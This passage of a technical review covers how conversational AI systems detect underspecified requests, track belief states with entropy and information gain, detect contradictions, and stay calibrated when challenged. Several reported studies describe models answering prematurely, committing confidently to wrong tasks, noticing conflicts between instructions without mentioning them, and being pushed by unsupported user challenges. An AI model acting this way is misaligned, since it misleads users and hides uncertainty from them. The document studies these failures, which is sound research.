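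| Questions when the true label indicates | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Questions until the user has given every detail | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Between 74 and 88% of the turns the probes picked were underspecified, compared with 54 to 58% of turns picked at random. Asking at the probes' turns worked much better for every model than asking equally often at random turns. But compared with no intervention, the probes significantly improved results only for Granite and Gemma. They made Qwen significantly worse and had no clear effect on Ministral. The recap, which needs no detector, did better than the probes for all four models, though the difference was clear only for Qwen and Granite.

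Better detection would have made little difference. Replacing the probe with the true labels raised success by at most 0.08, and for Qwen even the true labels did worse than no intervention. Part of the problem was that in 62 to 77% of the conversations controlled by the probe, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining details could answer.

Missed turns do little harm. In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them, and sells the rest for $2 each. The user starts with only the number of trays, and the probe gives a probability of 0.995 that the request is underspecified. Qwen3.5 9B asks how many muffins are on each tray, and the probability falls to 0.793. It then asks about the price, and the probability falls to 0.345. This is too low to trigger another question, so the model answers $144 without knowing about the donation. The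 user mentions the donation in the next turn, and the model corrects its answer to $108. The request is now complete, but the probability has risen slightly, to 0.403.

Across the four models, conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one. The simulated user always provided the remaining details, and the study scored only the final result. A real user who receives an answer of $144 may accept it and never mention the donation. The probes reduced the share of conversations with a premature answer from 92–99% to 23–69%, a benefit that the success rates in the table do not reflect.

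## Tracking what the user may want

A booking system can list every train that fits what the user has said so far and give each one a probability. This distribution is a belief state, and its entropy measures how uncertain the system still is about which train the user wants. The system updates the belief state after every reply and can use it to choose the next question. P(Sufficient) measures only the probability that the clues leave one answer, and Intent-Sim measures the spread of simulated replies to a single question.

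### One update, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a train from Oslo to Bergen, and four trains fit the request. They leave on Friday morning, Friday evening, Saturday morning and Saturday evening.

1. The system lists the four trains as candidates.
2. It gives each a probability based on the history. Nothing favours any of them yet, so each gets 0.25.
3. It computes the entropy, which is 2 bits.
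4. It compares possible questions by their expected information gain, a measure that goes back to Dennis Lindley in 1956:

EIG(a) = H(b) − Σₒ P(o | a) H(b | o)

Here b is the current belief state, a is a question and o is a possible reply. Either reply to "Do you want to travel on Friday?" leaves two trains, so the expected entropy is 1 bit and the gain is 1 bit. "Do you want the Friday morning train?" leaves 0 bits of entropy after a "yes", which has a probability of 0.25, and 1.58 bits after a "no". The expected entropy is therefore 1.19 bits and the gain is 0.81 bits, so the system asks the first question.

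5. The user says yes. The system removes the Saturday trains and rescales the other two to 0.5 each. The entropy is now 1 bit.

A yes/no question gains the most information when it splits the probability evenly, rather than the number of trains. If the history had favoured Friday morning at 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others, the entropy would be 1.36 bits. Asking about Friday would then gain 0.72 bits, and asking about the Friday morning train would gain 0.88. If the user answered "no" to the second question, three equally likely trains would remain and the entropy would rise to 1.58 bits, even though the expected entropy after a question is never higher than the entropy before it.

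The update also assumes that the user never misspeaks. If each reply is right with probability 0.9, a "yes" to the question about Friday leaves the four possibilities with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is then 1.47 bits instead of 1.

### Beliefs from text similarity

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, apply these steps to recommending products and films. Their method, CUP, starts with 300 candidates: the item the user wants and 299 others retrieved from the same catalogue. A text encoder turns each candidate c and the history h into lists of numbers, and CUP compares them by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The starting belief is

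b(c) = exp(sim(c, h)) / Σ exp(sim(c′, h)), summed over all candidates c′

The results sum to 1, but they need not match how often users want each item. The formula also keeps them close together, since the largest can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. Even if one candidate had a similarity of 1 and the other 299 had −1, the first would get a probability of only 0.024. The starting belief is therefore nearly flat, which helps explain why replacing it with equal probabilities made little difference in their tests.

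At each turn, a language model proposes answer options for every attribute of the remaining candidates. CUP computes the expected information gain of each question, then uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 50 ways the conversation could continue. The search simulates promising actions more often. CUP looks up the simulated replies in the candidates' attributes, so the simulations need no further calls to the language model. The search rewards correct recommendations and information gain, and penalises extra turns and wrong recommendations.

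After the real reply, CUP removes the candidates that contradict it, multiplies each remaining probability by the candidate's similarity to the updated history, and rescales. Bayes' rule would instead multiply by the probability that a user who wants that candidate would give the latest reply. Because CUP uses the whole history, early messages count again at every turn. Suppose two equally likely candidates have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the next three exchanges leave these unchanged. Their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 after the first exchange and 0.77 and 0.23 after the third, so the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.78 bits although the user has added nothing.

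Ling and colleagues tested CUP with Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small open-weight models. Llama 3.2 3B simulated the user, and conversations lasted at most five turns. CUP found the right item in 82 to 93% of conversations, compared with 56 to 78% for the best earlier method. The table shows how changing parts of the method affected the success rate with Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
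|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Information gain, one step ahead | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Search without information gain | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Full method, equal starting probabilities | 79.3% | 80.1% | 79.2% | 89.8% |
| Full method | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Looking several turns ahead helped more than information gain did, though combining the two worked best. The film results come from only 98 conversations, so one percentage point is about one conversation.

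Entropy also has little influence on when CUP stops asking. CUP recommends an item once its probability is at least 0.8 and the entropy is below half the maximum for the number of candidates left. With five or more candidates, the first condition guarantees the second. (CUP also stops when two or fewer candidates remain, or at the fifth turn.)

In one failed conversation, the right item rose from 73rd of 300 candidates to 11th of 53, then 6th of 11 and 3rd of 6, but CUP then recommended a different item. The questions had removed most of the candidates without separating the last few, and separating those matters most for the final choice.

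The test conditions were favourable. For each question, the simulated user's prompt included the option that matched the right item, so the replies should rarely have been wrong or contradictory. Real users misspeak and change their minds, and CUP can't restore a candidate it has removed.

### Beliefs from the model's own probabilities

A system can also get a belief state by asking a language model to choose among the candidates. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study how well existing models work out what a user wants. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of a series of decisions made when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's real task and how clearly the user has it in mind. The model has only the conversation so far, and at each turn it either continues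 it or commits to a task.

The tasks cover shopping, professional work and command-line computing. Each has fifteen candidates, one of which is correct. A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the correct candidate is a toy excavator, and becomes more specific as relevant details come up in the conversation.

After each turn, Dai and colleagues gave the model the history and the fifteen candidates in a separate thread. They labelled the candidates A to O in a new random order and asked for the letter of the one the user wanted. The probabilities of the letters give the belief state. To correct for any bias toward certain letters, they repeated the request without the history and subtracted the resulting log-probabilities. They divided the entropy of the belief state by its maximum, 3.91 bits, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

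When the initial request was vague, the fourteen tested models chose the right task on average 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line computing. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Dai and colleagues could compute entropy for only five of the models. The three GPT-5.4 models usually committed to a task within two turns, and their entropy hardly changed. Qwen3.5 9B asked more questions, and its entropy in shopping fell by 0.29, or 1.1 bits.

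The next table shows the share of all conversations in which each model committed confidently to the right or the wrong task. "Confident" means the entropy was below the median across all conversations, so the label is relative.

| Model | Shopping, right | Shopping, wrong | Professional work, right | Professional work, wrong | Command line, right | Command line, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
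| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.3% | 36.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 21.1% | 43.0% | 24.2% | 16.8% | 27.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3.3% | 33.7% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 4.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.6% | 35.6% | 11.6% | 48.4% | 7.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 42.8% | 13.7% | 31.6% | 9.4% | 30.6% |

In shopping, all five models were wrong in most of their confident commitments. Low entropy was still somewhat informative, as Qwen3.5 397B was right in 33% of its confident shopping commitments and 13% of its uncertain ones. GPT-5.4 mini showed the reverse pattern on command-line tasks, where it was right in 13% of its confident commitments and 24% of its uncertain ones. There were only about 85 of these tasks, so this reversal could be due to chance.

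Dai and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ranking the correct product higher among the candidates. On a separate test set of about 300 shopping tasks, the share of correct choices rose from 15% to 24%, and the share of confident wrong choices fell from 53% to 19%. The average fall in entropy over a conversation shrank from 0.29 to 0.15. Since the trained model chose correctly more often despite gaining less certainty, much of the original fall in entropy was probably unjustified.

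Models might benefit more from asking better questions than from getting better at updating their estimates of what the user wants. When 50 people took the assistant's role for five products, they found the right product 48% of the time, while the best model did so 37% of the time. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the conversations these people had led, the models' median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models were better at using good evidence than at obtaining it. This is encouraging for methods that plan questions, though five products are a small sample.

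The simulated users were realistic in at least one respect. Three models identified the product 41% of the time when real people described something they had bought, and 42% of the time when simulated users gave the description. But the real people already knew exactly what they wanted, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulated users' vague requests were realistic. Dai and colleagues also note that their simulator can't capture all user behaviour, including contradictions and changing preferences.

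### Entropy reduction as a reward

Rewarding a model for finding the right product requires knowing which product is right. *Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a film recommender for reducing its own entropy. The model writes several lists of recommendations from the same history, and the method counts how often each film appears, giving more weight to films near the top of a list. The entropy of these weighted frequencies measures the model's uncertainty. The reward for a message is the entropy before it minus the entropy after either the user's reply or the whole simulated conversation.

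This measure does not reach 0 when the model is certain. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model writes five lists of five films. If all five lists are identical, each film has a frequency of 0.2 and the unweighted entropy is 2.32 bits. If the lists have no film in common, the entropy is 4.64 bits. Over 300 conversations between people, the entropy fell by an average of 0.04 bits per turn, so the signal in an ordinary conversation is weak.

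Bai and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on pairs of messages, treating the one with the higher reward as preferred. Claude Sonnet 4 played the user. For comparison, they used the reward from an earlier method, CollabLLM. That reward combines finding the right film, a language model's rating of how interactive the message is, and brevity. The table gives the share of simulated conversations in which the model recommended the right film.

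| Training | INSPIRED | ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 25.4% |
| CollabLLM reward | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Entropy reduction after one turn | 27.9% | 31.6% |
| Entropy reduction over the conversation | 27.0% | 32.8% |

The lead over CollabLLM on INSPIRED is small, and that test set has only 99 conversations. The result on ReDial, which has 1,036, is stronger. The entropy reward did at least as well as a reward that uses the right answer, but the training process still used that answer indirectly. Bai and colleagues generated the conversations by using the CollabLLM reward to choose which message to continue from, then relabelled the pairs by entropy reduction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work without any record of what users wanted.

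A reward for a single turn can also discourage a useful question. In the train example, the user's "no" to the Friday morning train raised the entropy from 1.36 to 1.58 bits, so the question would earn a reward of −0.22 even though it stopped the system from booking the wrong train. Measuring the entropy reduction over the whole conversation avoids this negative reward if the answers to later questions make clear what the user wants. Neither reward depends on whether the final belief is right.

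### Measuring progress from the text

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, use the same idea to score a conversation after it has taken place. By semantic progress they mean the new and relevant information that the assistant's answers add. Their idealised formula counts possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be:

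gain = log₂ (possible worlds before the turn / possible worlds after the turn)

The formula assumes a finite number of worlds, all equally likely, and evidence that only rules worlds out. In the train example, the number of worlds falls from four to two and then to one, so each turn gains 1 bit and the total is 2 bits. A turn that repeats a fact rules out no worlds, so it gains 0 bits.

Nobody can list the possible worlds for an ordinary conversation, so He and colleagues estimate the gain from the text. Their program splits each answer into sentences, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and gives it a weight w for its similarity to the user's question. It treats the sentence as a noisy measurement of an unknown quantity in one direction. For a sentence whose list of numbers has length 1,

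gain = ½ log₂ (1 + w v / σ²)

where v is the remaining variance in that direction and σ² is the variance of the noise. With their default settings, v starts at 1 and σ² is 0.25. A sentence with a weight of 1 gains 1.16 bits the first time and reduces v to 0.2. If the assistant repeats it, the second gain is 0.42 bits. Repetition therefore earns less each time, but never quite nothing.

He and colleagues tested whether the conversation or response that scored higher in each pair was also the preferred one. It was in 84% of cases on MT-Bench, 66% on Chatbot Arena and 72% on UltraFeedback. Six language models acting as judges agreed with the preferences about as often, but they were at a disadvantage because they rated each response from 1 to 10 and ties counted as errors. Preferences also depend on style and accuracy, so this agreement is only indirect evidence that the score measures a fall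 in uncertainty.

The score can't reflect a contradiction. Suppose an assistant first says that a museum closes at five and later says six. The two sentences are so similar that the second would normally add a small positive gain, just as a repetition would. The calculation uses the direction of each measurement but not its result, so agreement and disagreement count the same, and the score can never fall. He et al. explain that a model that also estimated the noise could become more uncertain after inconsistent observations, but they fixed the noise to keep the calculation fast and simple.

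### When no possible world is left

The idealised formula fails when the user contradicts an earlier statement. Suppose the user says that they want to travel on Friday and later says Saturday. If the program treats both statements as certainly true, the number of possible trains falls from four to two and then to zero. The gain from the second statement is log₂(2/0), which is undefined. Treating it as infinite would make the contradiction the most informative turn possible, and the next turn would give 0/0, which is also undefined. CUP's update has the same problem if the replies rule out every candidate, because no probabilities remain to rescale.

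The calculation works again if it allows for errors. If each statement about the day is right with probability 0.9, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.47 after "Friday" and returns to 2 after "Saturday". The gains are 0.53 and −0.53 bits, which sum to 0. As in the Tuesday and Thursday example, the belief state is then the same as if the user had never named a day.

An empty list is at least easy to detect, but it doesn't prove a conflict. A user who rejects both Friday and Saturday also rules out all four trains, but they may want to travel on Sunday.

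### Goals missing from the list

A missing goal can do more harm when the user's replies leave another goal on the list than when they empty it. Suppose the user wants a Sunday morning train, but the system's list contains only four trains, all on Friday or Saturday. The user says no when asked about traveling on Friday and yes when asked whether they prefer the morning, which leaves only the Saturday morning train. The entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 0, and the system now assigns all its probability to the wrong train even though every reply was true.

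Ling and colleagues always included the right answer among the candidates, as did Dai and colleagues, so their success rates don't measure the errors that occur when it is missing. Bai and colleagues use no fixed list of candidates, but a film that the model never recommends still has a frequency of 0. Ling and colleagues suggest letting a language model generate the candidates but have not tested this.

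One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". In the Sunday example, suppose "something else" and the four trains each start at 0.2. Suppose also that a user whose goal is not on the list is equally likely to answer yes or no to each question. After the same two replies, Saturday morning has a probability of 0.8 and "something else" has 0.2, so the entropy is 0.72 bits.

The system now has a reason to ask, "Do you want the Saturday morning train?" The expected information gain is 0.72 bits, since a "no" would reveal that the user's goal is not on the list. Without the extra option, the gain would be 0, and a system that chose questions by information gain alone would never ask this one.

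## Detecting contradictions with earlier statements

When a user's statements contradict each other, a belief state can run out of candidates or return to its starting point. A program can instead look for contradictions directly by comparing each new message with earlier ones. This method needs only the text of the conversation, so it also works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

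### Comparing messages in pairs

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, an early dataset for this task. Paid participants continued existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said before. They produced 17,713 such conversations, and Nie and colleagues added an equal number of consistent ones.

Their detector takes the newest message and pairs it with each earlier message by the same speaker. An NLI model, trained to choose only between "contradiction" and "no contradiction", gives each pair a probability. The score is the highest of these:

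score = max p(contradiction | uᵢ, uₙ), over the speaker's earlier messages uᵢ

Suppose an assistant has sent three messages about a museum and now writes, "The museum closes at six."

| Earlier message | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|
| "The museum closes at five." | 0.92 |
| "Tickets cost 150 kroner." | 0.03 |
| "The café is on the second floor." | 0.04 |

The maximum contradiction probability is 0.92 and the average is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 detects the contradiction only when applied to the maximum. Ten more unrelated messages at 0.03 each would lower the average to 0.10 and leave the maximum unchanged. SelfCheckGPT averages its contradiction probabilities because every sampled answer is evidence about the same sentence, but in a conversation, contradicting one earlier statement is enough to make a new message inconsistent.

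Taking the maximum score makes false alarms more likely as the conversation grows, because each earlier message adds another pair that could be flagged by mistake. If 2% of consistent pairs score above the threshold and the errors are independent, a consistent message has a 6% chance of triggering a false alarm after three earlier messages and a 64% chance after fifty.

Comparing pairs also misses some conflicts. The detector never compares one speaker's statements with the other's, so it would miss the conflict if a user asked for an invitation for Tuesday and the assistant drafted one for Wednesday. It can also miss a conflict among three statements when any two of them could be true together. For example, a user might say that they have to be in Bergen by noon on Friday, that the trip takes seven hours, and that they will leave at eight that morning.

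Giving the NLI model the whole history as one text would in principle avoid both problems, but on conversations between people and chatbots this version was right only 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the pairwise version. It did better on DECODE's own test set, with 97% against 93%, but when Nie and colleagues deleted the contradicted messages, which made the conversations consistent, it labelled only 34% of them as consistent. The pairwise version labelled 78% as consistent. The whole-history model had apparently learned to spot messages written to contradict something, without needing the statements they contradicted.

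### False alarms in ordinary conversation

Half the conversations in these tests contain a contradiction, far more than usual. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran the pairwise detector on complete chatbot conversations, where 381 of 8,933 messages, or about 4%, were contradictions. The detector found 74% of them, or about 280, but it also raised about 900 false alarms, so only 24% of the messages it flagged were real contradictions.

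Every flagged message had a probability above 0.5, so the detector's probabilities were much too high for ordinary conversation. Training on balanced data explains at least part of this. If a probability is calibrated when half the messages are contradictions, one can adapt it by multiplying its odds by 381/8,552 (about 0.045), the ratio of contradictory to consistent messages. A probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes odds of 0.40 to 1, or a probability of 0.29. With this correction, a contradiction is more likely than not only if the original probability exceeds 0.96.

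### Checking claims against a store

A single message can contain several claims, some of them implied. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" implies that embroidery is one. VISTA, by Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), compares claims instead of whole messages:

1. A language model splits the assistant's reply into separate claims, using the history to work out what words such as "it" refer to.
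2. It checks each claim against a reference text and a store of claims from earlier replies.
3. It labels each claim that it can't verify as contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mostly opinions and personal details), or an abstention, such as "I don't know".
4. The program adds verified and out-of-scope claims to the store and leaves out the rest.

VISTA has separate labels for contradiction and lack of evidence, but both describe the assistant's reply. A claim lacks evidence when the sources don't support it, which is different from a user leaving something out of a request.

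Contradictions were rare in the datasets that Lewis and colleagues used for their main tests. Of 888 hand-labelled claims, 213 lacked evidence and only 8 were contradicted. For a separate test, they took 500 dialogues without reference text from a 2024 dataset by Sato and colleagues. In 250 of these, one participant contradicts their own earlier message, and the other 250 are consistent.

By default, steps 2 and 3 do not use the conversation itself. Lewis and colleagues added it, then removed the store to test the effect. They also asked each model directly, without splitting the reply into claims. The table shows F1 in percent.

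| Model | Store only | Store and conversation | Conversation only | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

Flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of 66.7, because half the flags would be correct and no contradictions would be missed. Four of the five models scored lower than this with only the store. Llama scored 67.0 when asked directly, but it did so by flagging nearly every dialogue.

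Adding the conversation helped every model, mainly by raising recall, the share of contradictory dialogues that the method flags. For DeepSeek-V3, recall rose from 21% to 61%, while precision, the share of flagged dialogues that are contradictory, fell from 95% to 90%. Claims can lose context when they stand alone. For example, "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" could be about two brothers, but in the dialogue they are clearly about one.

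Removing the store lowered GPT-5's score by 1 point, but it lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama by more than 20. The conversation already contains everything in the store, so the store must help by presenting earlier claims in a form that is easier to compare. Lewis and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit most, but general ability doesn't fully explain the pattern, because DeepSeek-V3 did well in their main tests.

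For GPT-5, a direct question worked better than the full procedure. Measured by F1, VISTA with the conversation did better than a direct question for three of the five models. Lewis and colleagues report four, which is the correct count when measured by accuracy.

False alarms would also be a problem for VISTA outside a balanced test. Given both the store and the conversation, GPT-5 found 86% of the contradictory dialogues and wrongly flagged about 14% of the consistent ones. If only 4% of replies were contradictory, as in the chatbot conversations, the same error rates would mean that only about 21% of flagged replies were contradictory.

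### Keeping statements in a graph

SKG-Eval, by Shil and Samui (2026), stores a conversation's statements in a graph to score it. A language model turns each reply into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "museum, closes at, 17:00". Subjects and objects become points, and each relation becomes a link between two points, labelled with the turn it came from. The program merges subjects whose names are similar enough, so later statements about the same thing attach to the same point. The language model also labels each relation as exclusive if it allows only one value, as birthplace does, or additive if it allows several.

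The program compares each new triple with the older ones attached to the same point. It measures how similar the two relations are and how similar the two objects are, then works through a list of rules. The first rule that applies sets the confidence that the statements contradict each other. These are the main ones:

| Rule | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only one relation is negated, and the objects are similar | Someone reads fiction, then does not read fiction | 0.95 |
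| The relations are opposites | Watering increases, then decreases, soil moisture | 0.88 |
| The relations are similar, but the numbers differ | Someone owns 3 dogs, then 1 dog | 0.92 |
| The relation is exclusive, and the objects are dissimilar | Two different birthplaces | 1 − object similarity |

Other rules skip pairs that aren't comparable, such as a fact and a hypothetical. The coherence score for a turn is 1 minus the highest confidence in a contradiction. If one reply says the museum closes at 17:00 and another says 18:00, the number rule gives a confidence of 0.92 and coherence falls to 0.08. But the number rule doesn't require an exclusive relation, so it could also flag statements that a museum closes at 17:00 on weekdays and 18:00 on Saturdays.

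Shil and Samui designed these rules to avoid three errors that they attribute to NLI models: missing a changed number in otherwise identical sentences (water boils at 100°C in one and 90°C in the other), missing opposites when the wording also changes, and overlooking a statement far back in a long text. The last error is less of a concern for the pairwise method because it never processes the whole history at once.

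Their case against NLI is mostly theoretical. They made only one direct comparison, on MultiChallenge, a set of long dialogues. When they replaced the rules with an NLI model, the rank correlation between the scores and people's ratings of whole conversations fell from 0.74 to 0.65. This supports the rules as a whole, but it doesn't show which errors the rules avoided.

The full system's scores also correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.74) than did those of GPT-4o given the whole conversation (0.61). However, contradictions determine only 30 to 40% of the basic SKG-Eval score for a turn, and relevance to the user's question counts for more. A good match with overall ratings is therefore weak evidence that the system detects contradictions well.

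A more direct test used six scripted conversations, each aimed at one part of the program. SKG-Eval had a mean F1 of 80%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o when it was given the conversation history. For changed numbers, the scores were 71% and 47%. Because Shil and Samui wrote the conversations around their own rules, the test mainly shows that the rules work as intended. In one script, the program is also supposed to react when "I wash dirty dishes" is followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor", although both can be true.

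### Revisions in software

A program that compares statements has to detect when the user has deliberately replaced one. In Shil and Samui's example, a user first gives a coffee brand's slogan as "Fueling your day" and later asks to change it to "Relax and unwind". SKG-Eval looks for the words "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead". If it detects a revision, it leaves the old slogan out of the comparison, so a reply that uses the new slogan doesn't count as a contradiction.

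Five words don't cover all the ways people revise a request. "Actually, make it Thursday" and "It's been moved" contain none of them, while the question "Did the price change?" contains one but doesn't revise anything. Shil and Samui list misread revisions among the program's failures, but they don't report a separate score for recognising revisions.

The main text describes the exemption as temporary, but the appendix describes marking the old statement as deprecated. If the exemption ended after one turn, the program would compare the old slogan with any later reply that repeated the new one, and could report a contradiction that the user had already resolved.

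Panda (2026), in *TWIST*, distinguishes more cases for memory software, which stores facts from long conversations for later use:

- In a contradiction, two incompatible statements stand with nothing to reconcile them.
- In a supersession, a later statement replaces an earlier one, and the record shows their order.
- In an acknowledged revision, the speaker openly says that they have changed their mind.
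- In a coexistence, two statements only seem incompatible, as when someone's hobbies are painting and pottery.
- In an uncertain update, the speaker hints at a change without stating one.

For example, if someone says they would never move back to Europe and later says they sometimes miss Sweden, that is at most a hint of a contradiction. If they instead say they have started applying for jobs in Stockholm, the software should detect the contradiction.

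Panda cites Zep, memory software that marks a replaced fact as no longer valid but keeps it with its dates. A system that does this can say both when a meeting is now scheduled and when it was originally planned. If it deleted the old date, it could give only the current one, and if it kept both without marking which was replaced, it might give the wrong date.

Panda tested whether software could check a draft message against a long conversation. The 161 drafts included some that contradicted what the recipient had said and others that only appeared to, for instance because they acknowledged a change of mind. Systems that retrieved passages and passed them to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini found 76 to 97% of the contradictions but wrongly flagged 16 to 43% of the harmless look-alikes. A commercial system designed to check consistency flagged at most 2% of the harmless drafts but found only 42%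 of the contradictions.

When Panda gave the models the relevant passages, every model found every contradiction. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right earlier statement. The results come from a draft paper, and Panda works for MindTwin, which makes such software.

Even if a program recognises a revision, the model still has to apply it correctly. Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, had nine models extract the date, time and party size from simulated restaurant bookings. The models got all three right 98% of the time when a single message contained the whole request. In longer conversations, they did so 85% of the time when the user changed their mind and 91% of the time when the user mentioned other people's bookings, so revisions caused more errors than that kind of distraction.

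### What a contradiction score describes

A contradiction in the text doesn't show that the answering model is uncertain. In the Tuesday and Thursday example, a detector might give the two statements a contradiction probability of 0.95. A model that always follows the latest message would still answer "Thursday" every time, with an entropy of 0. Another model might answer "Tuesday" half the time and "Thursday" the other half, with an entropy of 1 bit. The detector would give the same score in both cases because it doesn't use the models' answers. DECODE, VISTA and SKG-Eval were tested against labels or ratings of the text, not against the answering model's uncertainty.

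The score also depends on the detector. Nie and colleagues showed this by using their detector to choose among candidate replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of chosen replies that contradicted an earlier statement, according to the detector and to people.

| How the reply was chosen | Detector | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
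| Sampling, then choosing by detector score | 1.1% | 25.6% |

When replies were chosen for their low contradiction scores, the contradiction rate measured by the detector fell by 28 points, while the rate judged by people fell by only 6. Choosing replies this way favours those with contradictions that the detector misses. Nie and colleagues warn that the detector underestimates contradictions when it both selects and evaluates the replies.

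In SKG-Eval, Shil and Samui assigned each rule a constant confidence value, such as 0.95 or 0.88, that reflects how much they trust the rule. A value of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the flags with that value are correct.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

One can also ask the answering model whether statements conflict, though how well this works varies greatly between models. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where objects lay on a fictional map. The prompt let them either work out how two objects were related or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

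Training seems to matter more than size for detecting contradictions. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on chains of logical statements. Five instruction-tuned models detected none of the contradictions, and two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, detected almost none. Models trained to reason did better but were still unreliable. The paper suggests that instruction-tuned models complete the chain without checking whether it is consistent.

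A model that can recognise a conflict may still not mention it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles in one prompt, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. Neither role had priority. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but stated it in only 22% when given an ordinary task.

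The gap is partly due to different standards. The direct check counted any answer that described the roles as incompatible or in tension, while the 22% includes only answers stating that both roles could not be satisfied. Another 36% of ordinary answers mentioned some tension. By the looser standard, the rates are 72% and 58%, a gap of 14 points instead of 50. Even so, 42% of ordinary answers didn't mention the conflict.

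These results are only indirect evidence about contradictions with a user's earlier statements, because Lee and colleagues studied two instructions of equal standing given together in one prompt. In a conversation, the later statement may be a revision, so following it without comment can be right.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It distinguishes explicit revisions from new requests that conflict with earlier ones without any sign that the user has noticed. For example, a user asks for a trip suitable for their wife and children, then requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Sixteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, pointed out such conflicts in an average of 20% of ordinary answers. When asked to classify the latest message as a normal continuation,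 a revision or a conflict, they recognised 25% of the conflicts.

Wang and colleagues' models mostly failed to recognise the conflict, whereas Lee and colleagues' models often recognised it when asked. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues' question named the two roles, while Wang and colleagues' models had to find the conflict in the history themselves. A model can also notice more conflicts than it classifies correctly. In ordinary answers, GPT-5.5 pointed out 30% of the conflicts, but it classified only 12% correctly.

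Judging by the percentages, the test had about 60 conflicts, so results for individual models are rough. Some of the conflicts are also matters of judgement. Parents travelling with children could hire a babysitter and go to the jazz show, so a model that books it may have made a reasonable assumption without stating it.

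## What a challenge does to the model's confidence

To see how a challenge changes a model's confidence in an answer, researchers measure that confidence, dispute the answer, and measure it again. Contradiction detectors, by contrast, don't measure the answering model's confidence.

Suppose a model gives Oslo a probability of 0.6 and Bergen 0.4, so it answers "Oslo". The user objects, the probabilities change to 0.3 and 0.7, and the model now answers "Bergen". Confidence in the current answer has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, but confidence in the original answer has halved. Some studies report confidence in the current answer and others in the original one. A study that finds models become overconfident when challenged can therefore be compatible with one that finds they give in too easily.

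### Calibration at a fixed turn

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* tracks the model's confidence in its current answer. Its measure, ECE@T, is the expected calibration error of the answers at turn T alone. InfoECE instead groups turns by how much of the conversation has passed.

Pooling the turns can hide calibration errors. Suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.6, and 80% of answers are correct at the first turn but only 40% at the second. If both turns have the same number of answers, pooled accuracy is 60% and the pooled ECE is 0, although ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 20%.

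The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all small open-weight models from 2024. Each model first answered a question from TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SciQ, a set of science questions. A program then replied with one of eight messages, chosen at random. The messages included "Are you certain about that?", "That doesn't sound right to me" and a suggestion of a different answer, but none gave any evidence. The table shows the results for Llama in percent.

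| Score | TriviaQA, turn 1 | TriviaQA, turn 2 | SciQ, turn 1 | SciQ, turn 2 | Natural Questions, turn 1 | Natural Questions, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
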